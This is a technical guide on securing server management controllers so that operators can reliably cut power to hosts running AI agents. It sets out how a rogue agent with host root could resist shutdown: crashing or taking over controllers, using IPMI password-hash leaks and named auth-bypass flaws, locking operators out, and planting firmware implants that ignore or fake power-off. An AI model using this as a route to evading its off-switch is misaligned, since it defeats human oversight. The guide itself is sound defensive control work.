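A controller with a dedicated port has its own cable to a management switch. On a shared port, the controller uses one of the host's network connections, which saves a cable and a switch port for every server. According to Network World, however, sharing puts the controller on the same switch port and access list as the production server. Administrators write those access rules for the server's work, so a rule that lets neighbouring machines exchange data with the host may also let them reach its controller, unless somebody has added a separate rule for the controller's address.

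Sharing a network port with the host also makes the off-switch less dependable. HPE's *NIC teaming with Shared Network Port configurations* warns that traffic on the shared connection can slow iLO 5, and that iLO is unreachable for two to eight seconds at a time while the operating system loads or unloads its network drivers. These gaps hardly matter in ordinary use, but an agent with root on the host controls both the traffic and the drivers, so it might be able to keep the controller unreachable for much longer.

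Plugging a cable into the dedicated port doesn't always keep a controller off the host's network, because some controllers switch ports automatically. Supermicro (2014) describes a default setting called "failover", in which the controller uses the shared port if it finds no active connection on the dedicated one. With this setting, unplugging the management cable moves the controller onto the host's network. HPE's iLO 5 has a similar feature, but it is off by default. Dell's *Help Me Choose* lists the dedicated port as the default and recommended setting.

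Setting the controller to "dedicated only" and cutting power at the rack if the management switch fails is safer than relying on failover. Failover could keep the controller reachable after the switch fails, but only on the network the agent uses, which the operator's emergency machine may be unable to reach. ServeTheHome has found a dedicated-only option on every product it has seen, and also suggests blocking the controllers' network interfaces on the main network. The block is worth adding because an agent with host root may be able to change the controller's port setting but can't change a rule on the switch.

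A controller can also end up on the wrong network by accident. If its settings reset, it may request a new address from whatever network its port is connected to. Supermicro recommends fixed addresses, or automatically assigned ones limited to a secure range. Operators should check IPv6 as well as IPv4, because a network may give a controller an unplanned, publicly reachable IPv6 address.

### Laying out the network

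Dell describes an out-of-band network that typically has its own switch in each rack, connected to the management ports of servers, storage, switches and power distribution units. A virtual local area network (VLAN), which separates groups of traffic on the same switches, is cheaper. Separate switches are better for agent hosts because one configuration mistake can join two VLANs, but a carefully tested VLAN is far better than no separation.

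Neither arrangement stops one controller from attacking another on the same network. *The Backdoor in the Backplane*, a blog post by the vendor ColorTokens, makes this point about VLANs. An agent that took over its own host's controller could then use it to attack the rest of the fleet. Many switches have a port-isolation setting that lets each controller exchange traffic with a gateway but not with its neighbours. Controllers rarely need to communicate with one another, so this setting should cause few problems.

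The rules for an agent's host could look like this:

| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hosts, containers and virtual machines | Any controller | Block |
| One controller | Another controller | Block |
| Controllers | The internet and other internal networks | Block, except for named log and time servers |
| Monitoring server | Controllers | Allow, with a read-only account |
| Jump host | Controllers | Allow Redfish |
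| Approved staff devices | Jump host | Allow, through a virtual private network (VPN) |

A jump host is a guarded machine that staff must log in to before they can reach anything on the management network. It gives the operator one place to restrict access and record who logged in. No agent should run on the jump host or on the devices staff use to reach it. A coding agent on an administrator's laptop may have the same rights as the administrator and may be able to use a session that is already open.

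A single jump host could fail when the operator needs it, so there should be two, on different switches and away from the hosts they control. Staff in the building should be able to reach at least one of them without the VPN.

Management software can reconnect networks that the operator has separated. Dell's *Deploying and configuring OMIVV in a dual-NIC environment*, a guide to software that manages Dell servers through VMware, says that the usual setup connects VMware's management network to the out-of-band network. An agent that escaped from a virtual machine might use that connection to reach every controller. If the software needs access to both networks, it should run on a separate machine that doesn't forward traffic between them.

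A trusted tester checks the layout by trying to reach every controller from an agent's virtual machine, from its host and from a laptop plugged into a spare management port. IBM's *IPMI best practices* also recommends scanning for IPMI outside the trusted network, which can reveal a controller that has changed ports. These tests don't cover the internal link between a host and its own controller.

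### Why IPMI gives away material for guessing passwords

IPMI 2.0 has a weakness in its network login, which security databases list as CVE-2013-4786. A login has four steps:

1. The caller sends a username and a random number.
2. The controller replies with its own random number and a code calculated from the account's password.
3. The caller checks the code, then sends one of its own to prove that it knows the password.
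4. The controller confirms the login.

The code in step 2 is an HMAC, a value calculated from a message and a secret key. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key, but anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation. In IPMI, the key is the password *P* and the message *m* contains the session numbers, both random numbers, the controller's identifier, the requested privilege level and the username. The controller sends:

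*code* = HMAC(*P*, *m*)

Dan Farmer, who disclosed the weakness in 2013, explained in *File under... et tu, IPMI 2.0 specification?* that the code lets the caller check that it has reached the right controller. But the controller sends the code before the caller has authenticated. An attacker can stop after step 2 and calculate HMAC(*guess*, *m*) for one guess after another on their own hardware. If a result matches the code, the guess is the password.

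Limits on failed logins don't prevent this, because the attacker starts only one login, leaves it unfinished, and makes every guess without contacting the controller again. The attacker needs a valid username, but manufacturers often use the same one on every server. NVIDIA found that a controller's response time could also reveal which usernames were valid.

Manufacturers can't remove the weakness and still follow the standard. HPE's *HPSBHF02981 rev.2* (2018) says there is no fix because IPMI 2.0 requires the controller to send the code before the caller logs in. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support article last updated in August 2025, also says no patch exists. Debian's *CVE-2013-4786* notes that any device that implements the standard correctly is vulnerable.

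Some manufacturers have departed from the standard, with mixed results. Supermicro offers a stronger calculation for the code, but warns that it may not suit every environment and still recommends blocking UDP port 623, the network port IPMI uses. Network World reports that Supermicro also tried to stop the leak by adding a hardcoded password, which became a way to bypass the login.

NIST and HPE score the severity of this weakness differently because they count different consequences. NIST's *CVE-2013-4786 Detail* gives it 7.5 out of 10, counting only the loss of confidential information. HPE gives it 8.3 and includes the harm someone could do after guessing the password. HPE's approach is more useful here, since an agent with an administrator's password could disable the off-switch.

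### What Lava found in 2026

According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, researchers at Lava, a security company, found 36,872 controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. Of these, 24,650 returned a code calculated from a password before the caller had logged in. Moore's own scans found a similar number that did this. BTW Media, which dates Lava's scan to 6 May, rightly cautions that Lava counted internet addresses, not servers or companies, and that a code only gives an attacker a chance to guess the password.

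Many of the passwords would have been easy to guess. On 2,340 of the controllers, a named account had a password from a public wordlist, and another 6,240 responses matched a weak password for an empty username. Lava judged that attackers could recover about a third of the passwords from wordlists or predictable factory formats. In 2013, Farmer made what he called an unscientific scan of just over 1,000 controllers and found factory passwords on a little over 5%, and easily guessed passwords on another 5–10% of accounts. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but there is little sign that passwords have improved.

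Even a unique factory password can be easy to guess if its format is public. Supermicro now prints a different password on each server, but each is ten capital letters, and the username is still ADMIN. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every possibility in about an hour. HPE's factory passwords for iLO have eight characters, each a capital letter or a digit. In Lava's laboratory, a server with eight RTX 6000 PRO cards tried every combination in 32 seconds.

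Lava also recovered the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro servers at a GPU rental company. The researchers didn't log in, and the company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. Supermicro told Lava it would review its default passwords for future hardware. HPE sent only an automated acknowledgement, according to Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*.

Lava's HPE test works out at about 88 billion guesses a second. At that speed, trying every possible password would take:

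| Random password | Possibilities | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 capital letters or digits (HPE's factory format) | 2.8 trillion | 32 seconds |
| 10 capital letters (Supermicro's factory format) | 141 trillion | About 27 minutes |
| 8 letters of either case or digits | 218 trillion | About 41 minutes |
| 12 letters of either case or digits | 3.2 × 10²¹ | About 1,200 years |
| 16 letters of either case or digits | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | About 17 billion years |

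The average search takes half as long as trying every password, and more GPUs would shorten it further. With a thousand times the hardware, an attacker could try every 12-character password in little more than a year, but trying every 16-character password would still take millions of years. Supermicro's 2014 advice to use at least eight characters is no longer adequate. An agent may also have GPUs within reach, since many AI servers contain eight.

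Blocking internet access to the controller on an agent's host removes only part of the risk, because an agent inside the company can still reach the same code if the internal network has a route to the controller.

### Turning off IPMI and replacing passwords

The most effective remedy is to turn off IPMI over the network wherever Redfish can do the same job. HPE and Dell recommend disabling it if nobody needs it. Oracle has turned IPMI 2.0 sessions off by default since version 5.0.0 of its controller firmware, and prefers its own version of IPMI, which runs over an encrypted connection. Operators should also block UDP port 623 at the switch or firewall, because a factory reset could turn IPMI back on.

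Before making the change, the operator needs a list of everything that still uses IPMI, including monitoring, cluster fencing and the emergency power-off script. Any of these could stop working without an obvious error. If one of them can't move to Redfish, the operator should allow IPMI only from the machine it runs on and disable the weakest login options, such as anonymous accounts and cipher suite 0, which lets a caller skip the password check. IBM sensibly recommends cipher suite 17 over the older suite 3, but with either one the controller sends a password hash before the caller has logged in, so an attacker can still guess passwords offline.

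Every controller needs its own long, random password, even with IPMI off. Lava warns that a stolen password often works on other controllers in the same organisation. IPMI adds to this risk because the controller has to store the password in a form it can use to calculate the code, so an agent that got into one controller's memory might be able to read it. IPMI 2.0 allows passwords of up to 20 characters, so a random 16-character password will fit.

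Redfish sends the password over an encrypted connection, so the script must first check the controller's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right controller. Many controllers come with certificates that ordinary software doesn't trust, and administrators often set their scripts to skip the check. If an agent then took over the controller's address, the script would send it the password. A better method is to record each controller's certificate in advance and accept only that one. The emergency script should accept the recorded certificate even after it expires, because otherwise the script couldn't shut down the host and the agent would keep running.

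### Designing the shutdown credential

The person who stops an agent needs permission to turn off the host, but not to install firmware or create accounts. ServeTheHome notes that modern controllers have roles below administrator, and HPE lists role-based access among iLO's features. Manufacturers divide these permissions differently. The best choice is a role that only allows logging in, reading the power state and changing it. Where no role is that narrow, the fallback is Redfish's standard Operator role, which can usually change the power state but not manage accounts, though it can also change some other settings.

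The operator should try each action to confirm that the account can send ForceOff but can't add an account, open the remote console or update firmware.

A power-only account limits the damage from a stolen password, but a copy of the agent with that password could still shut down other people's servers or restart the host, because Redfish uses the same action to turn a host on and off. After the power-off, staff will need a separate administrator credential to change passwords and stop other software from turning the host back on. That credential can stay locked away until the host is off.

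**Storage.** The shutdown credential must not be anywhere the agent or its tools can read. This rules out the credential store that supplies the agent's own passwords, as well as any source code, shared documents, support tickets and chat messages the agent can search. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a single store in July, so a separate folder in the same store offers little protection. The operator could keep an encrypted copy on each jump host and a printed copy in a safe. The automatic login checks recommended earlier also need this credential, so they should run on a jump host.

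Controllers that support a central staff directory can use it for everyday logins, which makes it easy to remove people who leave. The emergency account, however, should be local to the controller. If operators could log in only through the directory, an outage would keep them from using the off-switch, and an agent that gained control of the directory could lock them out or give itself access. For the same reason, the emergency login should not require a second factor that depends on an online service. The shutdown script should use the controllers' numeric addresses in case name lookup is down.

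A shared emergency account makes it harder to tell who used it. The jump hosts' login records can show who did, if each person logs in there under their own name. Staff should change the emergency password after every real use and whenever someone who knew it leaves, then check that the new one works. If a controller locks accounts after repeated failures, an agent with a route to the login page could lock the operator out by entering wrong passwords. Limiting logins to the jump hosts' addresses prevents this.

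Operators should run at least one drill with the VPN and the identity service disconnected, because they may need the credentials during an incident when those services are down.

### Whether to require two people

Requiring a second person to approve a power-off makes it harder for one careless, malicious or deceived employee to shut down a whole fleet, and a thief would need more than one person's login. But it also delays the power-off. An agent with host root may need only seconds to change an unprotected controller, while finding a second person at night could take many minutes.

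Suppose each person on call has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the others. If the procedure requires two particular people, there is an 81% chance that both will answer in time. If any two of four people can approve, the chance that at least two will answer in time is more than 99%, but they still have to read the request and decide.

For a single host that runs an agent, one person should be able to force the power off without approval. A mistaken power-off usually just interrupts some work, but a late one could give the agent time to spread to other machines. Requiring approval from a second person is easier to justify for turning the host back on, using the administrator's credential or changing the controller's settings, because these are usually not urgent and a mistake could let the agent run again.

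A general rule for shutting down hundreds of hosts is harder to set, because a false alarm could interrupt a hospital's service or weeks of computation. The operator can agree on conditions in advance, such as confirmation that an agent has root access on two hosts, and let one person order the shutdown when they are met. In other cases, requiring approval from any two members of a large group is reasonable. The approval system must not depend on the network or identity service that the agent may have disrupted.

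### Provisioning software as another holder of the power switch

Provisioning software installs and configures servers automatically. To turn on a machine and choose what it boots from, the software needs network access to the controller and a password. Anyone who can give the software instructions may therefore have some control over the off-switch without knowing the password.

Ironic, the component that manages physical servers in the open-source cloud system OpenStack, had a flaw of this kind. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), an advisory published on 8 July, explains that users with permission to deploy a server directly through Ironic, or to start manual cleaning or servicing with steps of their choice, could include a step that sent raw IPMI commands to the server's controller. The flaw, CVE-2026-54423, affected releases from 22.1.0 onwards and was fixed in versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2,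 35.0.2 and 37.0.1.

Ironic sent these commands, so a firewall that allowed only Ironic to reach the controllers would not have stopped them. Closing KCS would not have helped either, because the commands arrived over the management network. How much a user could do depended on the controller and the rights of Ironic's account, but raw commands can change passwords and network addresses. An agent with permission to set up its own test servers could have reached level (c) this way without escaping its virtual machine.

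The patches block raw commands in certain provisioning methods. OpenStack warns that they may break existing workflows, which is a reason to test them but not to delay them for long. Ironic also accepts raw commands through a separate route that OpenStack restricts to system administrators, so those accounts are as sensitive as the controller's own password.

Patching this flaw doesn't remove the underlying risk, because Ironic still has to control the servers' power. Agents should not have permission to deploy, clean or service physical servers, and their access tokens should not work on the provisioning system. If an agent needs to request new machines, a separate service can accept a few fixed requests and pass them to the provisioning system. The provisioning software should log in with its own account, so that an operator can disable that account during an incident without losing the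 emergency account.

### How the US government's guidance compares

The NSA and CISA published *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers* in June 2023, and much of its advice matches the measures above. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the guidance recommends replacing default passwords, giving each administrator a separate account, isolating controllers on a VLAN and limiting which machines can contact them. It also recommends checking for updates monthly or quarterly, monitoring the firmware for unexpected changes and securing unused controllers.

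These are good measures against an attacker who approaches over the network. They are less complete against one who already has host root:

| Advice from the NSA and CISA | What an agent's host also needs |
|---|---|
| Strong passwords and separate accounts | Closed in-band channels, so that host root can't change the accounts |
| A VLAN for controllers | Isolation between controllers, and the host's internal network link turned off |
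| Limited internet access, with an exception for updates | Updates that staff download elsewhere and install from the jump host |
| Regular firmware updates | A controller that refuses updates from the host |

Three accounts of the guidance, from Industrial Cyber, SecurityWeek (*CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*) and iTnews (*CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*), list no measure for closing KCS or the other channels from the host. Industrial Cyber also quotes a passage stating that administrators have to manage controllers through commands sent over the network, although some tools manage them from the host. The guidance does tell operators to follow their manufacturer's hardening instructions. Some of those include measures for the in-band channels, but an operator would have to know to look for them.

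The guidance is meant to keep attackers from misusing a controller, so an operator could satisfy it by disconnecting the controller altogether. That would be reasonable for a server that nobody manages remotely, but it would leave an agent's host without this off-switch.

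## Known controller vulnerabilities and what they mean for shutdown

Closed channels and network rules protect the off-switch only if the controller's firmware enforces them. A flaw in that firmware may let an agent skip a login or reopen a channel. Manufacturers and researchers describe such flaws in advisories. Most flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them across different vendors' documents, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score doesn't measure whether an agent could keep an operator from powering off a host, so the operator should read each advisory with five questions in mind:

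1. Can an agent reach the flaw from the host, from the management network, or from both?
2. Does the agent need a login to use it?
3. Does the flaw give control of the controller, or only crash it?
4. Can the agent make a change that persists?
5. Is a fix installed on this particular server?

Which defences help depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, since blocking traffic at the network switch doesn't affect connections inside the server. A flaw that an advisory calls "remote" may also be reachable from the host. For example, Eclypsium reported that attackers could exploit one group of MegaRAC flaws either through Redfish or from a compromised host operating system.

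A flaw that requires a login still matters if an agent could steal one. Monitoring systems often use read-only accounts, and some flaws give these accounts more access than intended. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes CVE-2026-20094, which lets a read-only user of some Cisco controllers run commands as root. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* describes a flaw that lets read-only users of IBM's OpenBMC controllers make themselves administrators. Read-only accounts are still the right choice for monitoring, but operators should guard them like administrator accounts until the fix is in place.

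Severity ratings can obscure whether a compromise would survive a reset. CVE-2026-65221 is a flaw in how one vendor's controllers restore saved settings. Moore rates it as medium, although it allows a change that a reset doesn't remove. He also found a default key in Huawei's controller firmware that gives full administrative rights and keeps working after staff reset the password.

The last question is about an installed fix because an operator who has dealt with one advisory may still be exposed to a newer flaw. IBM fixed a crash in its Power servers' controllers in firmware version FW1110.20, but that version still lets read-only users become administrators. IBM did not fix that flaw until FW1110.30.

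### Why a crash can be enough

A crashed controller can't carry out a ForceOff, but the host and the agent keep running. To delay a power-off, an agent therefore only has to crash the controller, which doesn't require a password or running its own code there. A failed attempt to take over the controller may also crash it.

Many controllers recover after a restart. Moore found that a reset on HPE's iLO 4 took 45 to 90 seconds to restore the service he was testing. A single crash might leave the operator without the controller for only a minute or two, but an agent could crash it again whenever it came back. If the flaw is in a network service, one agent might also be able to crash the controllers of many hosts at once.

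CVSS gives crashes lower scores than takeovers because it measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A takeover usually harms all three, while a crash harms only availability. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone on the network can easily exploit without a login scores 9.8 if it gives full control of the controller and 7.5 if it only makes the controller completely unavailable.

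IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* gives a still lower score, 5.3, to the crash mentioned above, which needs no login and affects the web service through which operators using Redfish send the power-off command. The score is low because IBM rated the loss of availability as "low", which in CVSS means interruptions or reduced performance, not a complete outage.

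Operators can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances. If they mark availability as highly important, IBM's 5.3 rises to 6.1. If a test on a spare server also shows that the flaw can make the controller completely unavailable, the score rises to 9.3. The adjusted score is a better basis for deciding what to patch first on an agent's host.

Severity scores can also understate the harm of a takeover. IBM scored the read-only flaw 6.5 and counted no loss of availability, presumably because the flaw doesn't interrupt the controller directly. But someone who has become an administrator could change the operator's password, which would prevent the operator from sending a ForceOff just as a crash would.

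If a controller doesn't respond within a set time, perhaps 60 seconds, the operator should cut the power at the rack without first working out why. Monitoring should also raise an alert when a controller restarts unexpectedly, especially if several restart together.

### Three recent cases

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a way to bypass the Redfish login in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*. CVE-2026-20093 was the most serious of ten flaws that Cisco fixed in its Integrated Management Controller (IMC), according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026). On 15 September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed OpenBMC flaws that let attackers bypass the IPMI login and gain higher privileges.

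| Question | AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | Cisco IMC, CVE-2026-20093 | OpenBMC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can an agent reach it? | Management network and Redfish host interface | Any network with a route to the web interface, including the host's | Any network with a route to the IPMI service |
| Does it need a login? | No | No | Not for the login bypass |
| Control or crash? | Control | Control, by changing an administrator's password | Control |
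| Can a change persist? | Yes, as a new account or altered firmware | Yes, as a changed password | Yes, as a new account or changed password |
| Where is the fix? | In the server maker's firmware, based on AMI's patch | In Cisco's updated releases | In the server maker's firmware, once it includes the OpenBMC fix |

The MegaRAC flaw is the most serious of these for a host that runs an agent, because closing KCS doesn't block it. The flaw also removes the need for a password on the Redfish host interface, so an agent in a container that shares the host's network might go from level (a) to level (c) without gaining host root. The operator should install the fix and also turn off the internal link.

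On 25 June 2025, CISA added the MegaRAC flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, the first baseboard management controller flaw it had listed. Eclypsium's staff explain in a recorded discussion that CISA checks reports of real attacks before it lists a flaw, so the listing is good evidence that attackers had used this one. The lack of a listing is much weaker evidence that a controller is safe. According to Moore, attackers were breaking into servers through CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in HPE's iLO, years before CISA listed any controller flaw.

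The Cisco flaw could disable the off-switch in one step. Anyone who can reach the controller's web interface can change any user's password, including the one the operator needs in an emergency. runZero gives these fixed releases for Cisco's C-Series rack servers when they run in standalone mode:

- M5 servers on version 4.3 need 4.3(2.260007) or later.
- M6 servers need 4.3(6.260017) or later on version 4.3, or 6.0(2.260044) or later on version 6.0.
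- Servers on version 4.2 or earlier have to move to a fixed release in a newer series.

Cisco also builds other products on these servers, including its Secure Firewall Management Center. Operators should include these products in their search, because an agent that took over a firewall's management system might be able to open a route to every controller.

Kerner reports that the OpenBMC login bypass lets an attacker log in as any user. Each company that builds on OpenBMC has to deliver the fix in its own firmware, including Supermicro for its newest servers and NVIDIA for its BlueField cards. In 2021, Google researchers found another login bypass in OpenBMC's network IPMI program, with a CVSS score of 10. The program's long public history therefore doesn't guarantee that its login is secure.

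Turning off IPMI over the network keeps attackers from reaching the OpenBMC flaws, and the operator can still send a ForceOff through Redfish. It doesn't protect against the MegaRAC flaw, which is in Redfish itself. Moore also lists five flaws in vendors' Redfish and web services, one of which gives root access without a login. Redfish is still the better choice, but it needs the same network restrictions as IPMI.

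### Moore's 2026 study

The OpenBMC disclosure was part of a much larger project. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and extracted a complete set of files from 168 of them. He converted the programs back into readable code, used language models to look for weaknesses, then tried to disprove each lead. He also ran firmware in emulators, which imitate a controller's hardware. Six complete firmware images from four vendors started up, and testing them revealed two login bypasses.

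Moore tested fewer products on real hardware, using nine servers of five models from two vendors, and recorded 15 demonstrations of code running where it shouldn't. For most other vendors, a "confirmed" finding is based on the code, emulation or harmless probes of live devices. Such a finding is enough reason to look for a patch, but it doesn't prove that an attack would work reliably on a particular server.

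Moore rated nine of the 123 confirmed findings critical and 14 high. He drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors and reserved 35 CVE numbers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* mentions only "more than a dozen" new flaws, a looser count of the same research.

Most of the reported vulnerabilities require a login to exploit. Four chains of flaws, on three vendors' firmware, let an attacker without a login gain administrator rights on the controller. Moore found it harder to go from administrator rights to altering the firmware, and harder still to reach the host's own software. An agent trying to avoid a shutdown would not need to do either, because administrator rights are enough to lock the operator out.

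The affected products on runZero's list are OpenBMC, Supermicro's IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, H3C's HDM, Fujitsu's controllers and Raritan's power equipment. runZero is withholding technical details until each vendor's disclosure period ends. Moore also confirmed nine findings in products from Eaton, another maker of power equipment. An operator who plans to cut power at the rack should ask the same five questions about the power equipment there.

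Updating firmware doesn't fix a weak password. On company networks, Moore found 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory passwords. Of these, 269 ran firmware version 2.82, the last that HPE had released for iLO 4. Among newer generations, one of 4,185 iLO 5 controllers and none of 2,342 iLO 6 controllers had a factory password.

In an earlier, smaller audit, two NVIDIA researchers, Tereshkin and Zabrocki, found 18 bugs, according to Moore's history of the field. They presented them at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. The most Moore confirmed for any single vendor was 12, for both Dell and H3C. Researchers don't all count bugs in the same way, but the comparison suggests that a broad search misses flaws that a closer one would find. A vendor with few findings in Moore's study may simply have had less scrutiny.

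### Why the exposure counts differ

Moore also measured how many controllers and similar devices people could reach. For the public internet, he ran 79 searches on Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, which produced 170,869 addresses to probe. For company networks, he used a sample from runZero's customers. His slides contain two sets of public figures:

| Population | Devices that responded | Baseboard controllers | Devices answering IPMI | Devices that gave out a password hash |
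|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet, larger total | 126,151 | 83,659 | 40,634 | 24,129 (59% of those answering IPMI) |
| Public internet, smaller total | 125,430 | 82,455 | 50,945 | 23,288 (46%) |
| Company networks | 130,448 | 130,430 | 72,996 | 61,817 (85%) |

Kerner's figure of roughly 51,000 IPMI devices matches the smaller total, and he describes a search that combined Shodan with IPMI probes of the whole IPv4 internet. The larger total includes fewer IPMI devices, possibly because it leaves out some of those probes. Help Net Security reported that 67% of the controllers in Lava's smaller search gave out a password hash, which IPMI sends before login because of CVE-2013-4786.

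Press and publicity figures add to the confusion. TechRadar reports 86,000 controllers on the internet, which is close to Moore's count, and says that 54% had at least one of the flaws he describes, a percentage that does not appear in his slides. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, an announcement for Moore's talk, cites a scan of more than 140,000 devices and says that three out of four internet-facing IPMI hosts leak "passwords and system data". System data is broader than password hashes, and an announcement written before the talk may rely on earlier results.

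Moore also gives two estimates of how many devices are "trivially" exploitable, meaning that an attacker wouldn't have to crack a password hash:

| Moore's slides | Public internet, before and after his findings | Company networks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hat | 2.0% to 22.9% | 8.3% to 29.2% |
| DEF CON | 8% to 21% | 12% to 30% |

The DEF CON figures include default and weak passwords, which probably explains why they start higher. In both versions, the rise reflects flaws that Moore had just discovered in existing firmware. The devices were easier to attack than a month earlier only because more people knew about the flaws.

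The public totals include 27,796 devices that Moore identified as honeypots, which are decoys for attracting and studying attackers. The company sample has none, so company networks look worse by comparison. If all 28,785 of the trivially exploitable public devices in the Black Hat slides were real controllers, they would make up about 35% of the controllers on the internet, compared with 29% in company networks. The figures therefore don't show which group is more exposed.

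Moore co-founded runZero, which sells products that find and assess devices on a network, so it benefits when companies worry about devices they haven't found. Its customers' equipment may also differ from that of other companies. Neither point makes the findings wrong, and Moore has published his scanner, OOBscan, as open-source software so others can repeat his measurements. But operators learn more from scanning their own controllers than from these percentages.

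OOBscan can also carry out some of the bypasses it looks for, so operators should try it on a spare server first and run it from a machine that no agent can reach. They should store the results securely, because a list of vulnerable controllers would save an agent much of the work of finding them.

### What the language models contributed

Moore's project used 38 billion tokens in a month. Most were material the models read repeatedly, and the models generated only 161 million. Half of the total went on measuring exposure, 5% on unpacking and analysing firmware, and 6% on developing exploits.

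If re-reading a million tokens costs $0.50 and generating a million costs $25, the month's work would cost roughly $23,000, or less than $200 per confirmed finding. Prices vary by model, and the estimate excludes salaries and hardware, but a criminal group or a small security company could still afford it.

Token counts understate the effort of checking the models' work. Moore's team raised 620 leads during the firmware audits, and many of the experiments that followed failed. In one comparison, eight models examined the same part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware for 12 known weaknesses. All eight reported the same six, but two others were each reported by only one model. Some answers overstated a problem or described a security check that didn't exist. Running several models therefore finds more flaws, but someone still has to check which reports are true.

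People directed this work, and they could break a server without anyone trying to stop them. An agent acting alone on a monitored host would have less time, and a failed test might crash the controller and alert the operator.

An agent might exploit a published flaw on an unpatched server instead of discovering a new one. With host root, it would have a real controller to test the flaw on. For most operators, patching known flaws is therefore more urgent than worrying about how well agents can find new ones.

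### Delays in patching

A fix for shared firmware has to pass through several companies. AMI, for example, corrects MegaRAC and sends the new code to server makers. Each maker combines it with its own changes, tests it and releases an update for each model, which the operator then has to install. Owners of different servers can therefore wait very different lengths of time for the same fix. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies whose servers may contain MegaRAC.

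Server makers can take years to release a fix. QCT announced its fix for CVE-2019-6260 more than three years after the flaw became public. CISA confirmed that attackers were using CVE-2024-54085 only about three months after its disclosure. An operator whose server maker took four months to release an update would have had no fix when those attacks were under way.

Old flaws also persist after a fix exists. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes how runZero's project found a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 firmware that already had a CVE number from 2024. Of the project's 620 leads, 45 were already known flaws.

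Publishing a fix can increase the risk for servers that haven't received it yet. Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* describes a flaw in EDK II, shared code that many manufacturers use for a host's boot firmware. The project released its fix earlier than planned, which made the details public while server owners still depended on their manufacturers for an update. The flaw isn't in a management controller, but controller firmware reaches servers through the same supply chain.

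Keeping a flaw secret for longer may not help much. Damien Miller, a developer of the widely used remote login program OpenSSH, says in ETN's *Liian pitkä salasana avaa Linux-palvelimen hyökkääjälle* that AI agents have independently found the same bugs, sometimes within hours. He now considers long periods of secrecy dangerous. If controller flaws follow the same pattern, operators should expect shorter notice and more frequent updates.

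Operators can't make AMI or a server maker release a fix sooner, but they can shorten their own part of the delay. They need a list of every server's model, firmware family and installed version, so they can tell within an hour which hosts an advisory affects. They also need a spare server of each model for testing updates. A flaw that an agent can reach from the host without a login justifies moving agents off the affected hosts the same day. A flaw that requires an administrator's password and is reachable only from the jump host can usually wait for planned maintenance.

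### When there is no fix

Some controllers will never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them, and others may not get one for months. Whether an agent can keep running on a host with an unpatched controller depends mostly on where the flaw is and what it allows.

If the flaw is in a network service that the operator doesn't need, such as IPMI, the operator can turn the service off and keep using the controller. If the operator needs the service, as with Redfish, only the jump hosts should be able to reach it. This is a reasonable long-term arrangement for a flaw that an agent can't reach from the host, as long as someone regularly tests the network rules.

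A flaw that can be reached from the host is harder to contain. The operator can try to close the channel that leads to it, then have a trusted tester with host root check whether the flaw is still reachable. If it is, agents that might gain host root shouldn't run on that host. Putting the agent in a virtual machine reduces the risk, but if the agent escapes, the operator could lose the off-switch as well.

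If a flaw can only crash the controller, it might still be acceptable to run an agent on the host, as long as the operator has a tested way to cut the host's power at the rack. If the flaw gives control of it, the operator should treat rack power as the main off-switch and use the controller only for convenience. In that case, it may be simpler to use the server for other work and run agents on newer machines.

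Installing a fix closes the flaw but doesn't remove accounts an agent has already created or firmware it has altered. If an agent could have reached the flaw before the update, the operator should inspect the controller before trusting it again, even if it now reports the correct version number.

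## Detecting and removing firmware implants

A firmware implant is malicious code in the controller's flash memory. Installing one takes more skill than changing a password but is much harder to undo. The implant survives reinstallation of the host and, as Moore notes, replacement of the host's disks, so a rebuilt host may have an off-switch that no longer works.

### What an implant could do to a shutdown

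On many controllers, an ordinary Linux program stored in the flash chip handles power commands. Anyone who can replace the firmware can replace this program and so change how the controller responds to a ForceOff command.

| What the implant could do | Consequence for the operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore ForceOff | The host keeps running | Inferred from the controller's role in the power circuit |
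| Report "Off" while the host runs | The operator stops trying | Inferred, but a known implant has faked other reports |
| Turn the host on later | The agent's programs may start again | Inferred, since turning the host on is a normal function |
| Keep running on auxiliary power | ForceOff doesn't stop the implant | Follows from the controller's design |
| Fake a firmware upgrade | The implant stays after the apparent repair | Observed in iLOBleed |
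| Wipe the host's disks repeatedly | Data and evidence are lost, even after a reinstall | Observed in iLOBleed |

No known public report describes an implant that interfered with a power-off, but the first three effects are still plausible because the controller already does everything they require.

The implant could also tamper with a host after a clean reinstall. Moore cites 2019 research in which HPE's iLO 4 and Dell's iDRAC controllers could read and write a host's memory without its operating system detecting it. Operators should therefore check the controller before rebuilding the host.

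### What happened with iLOBleed

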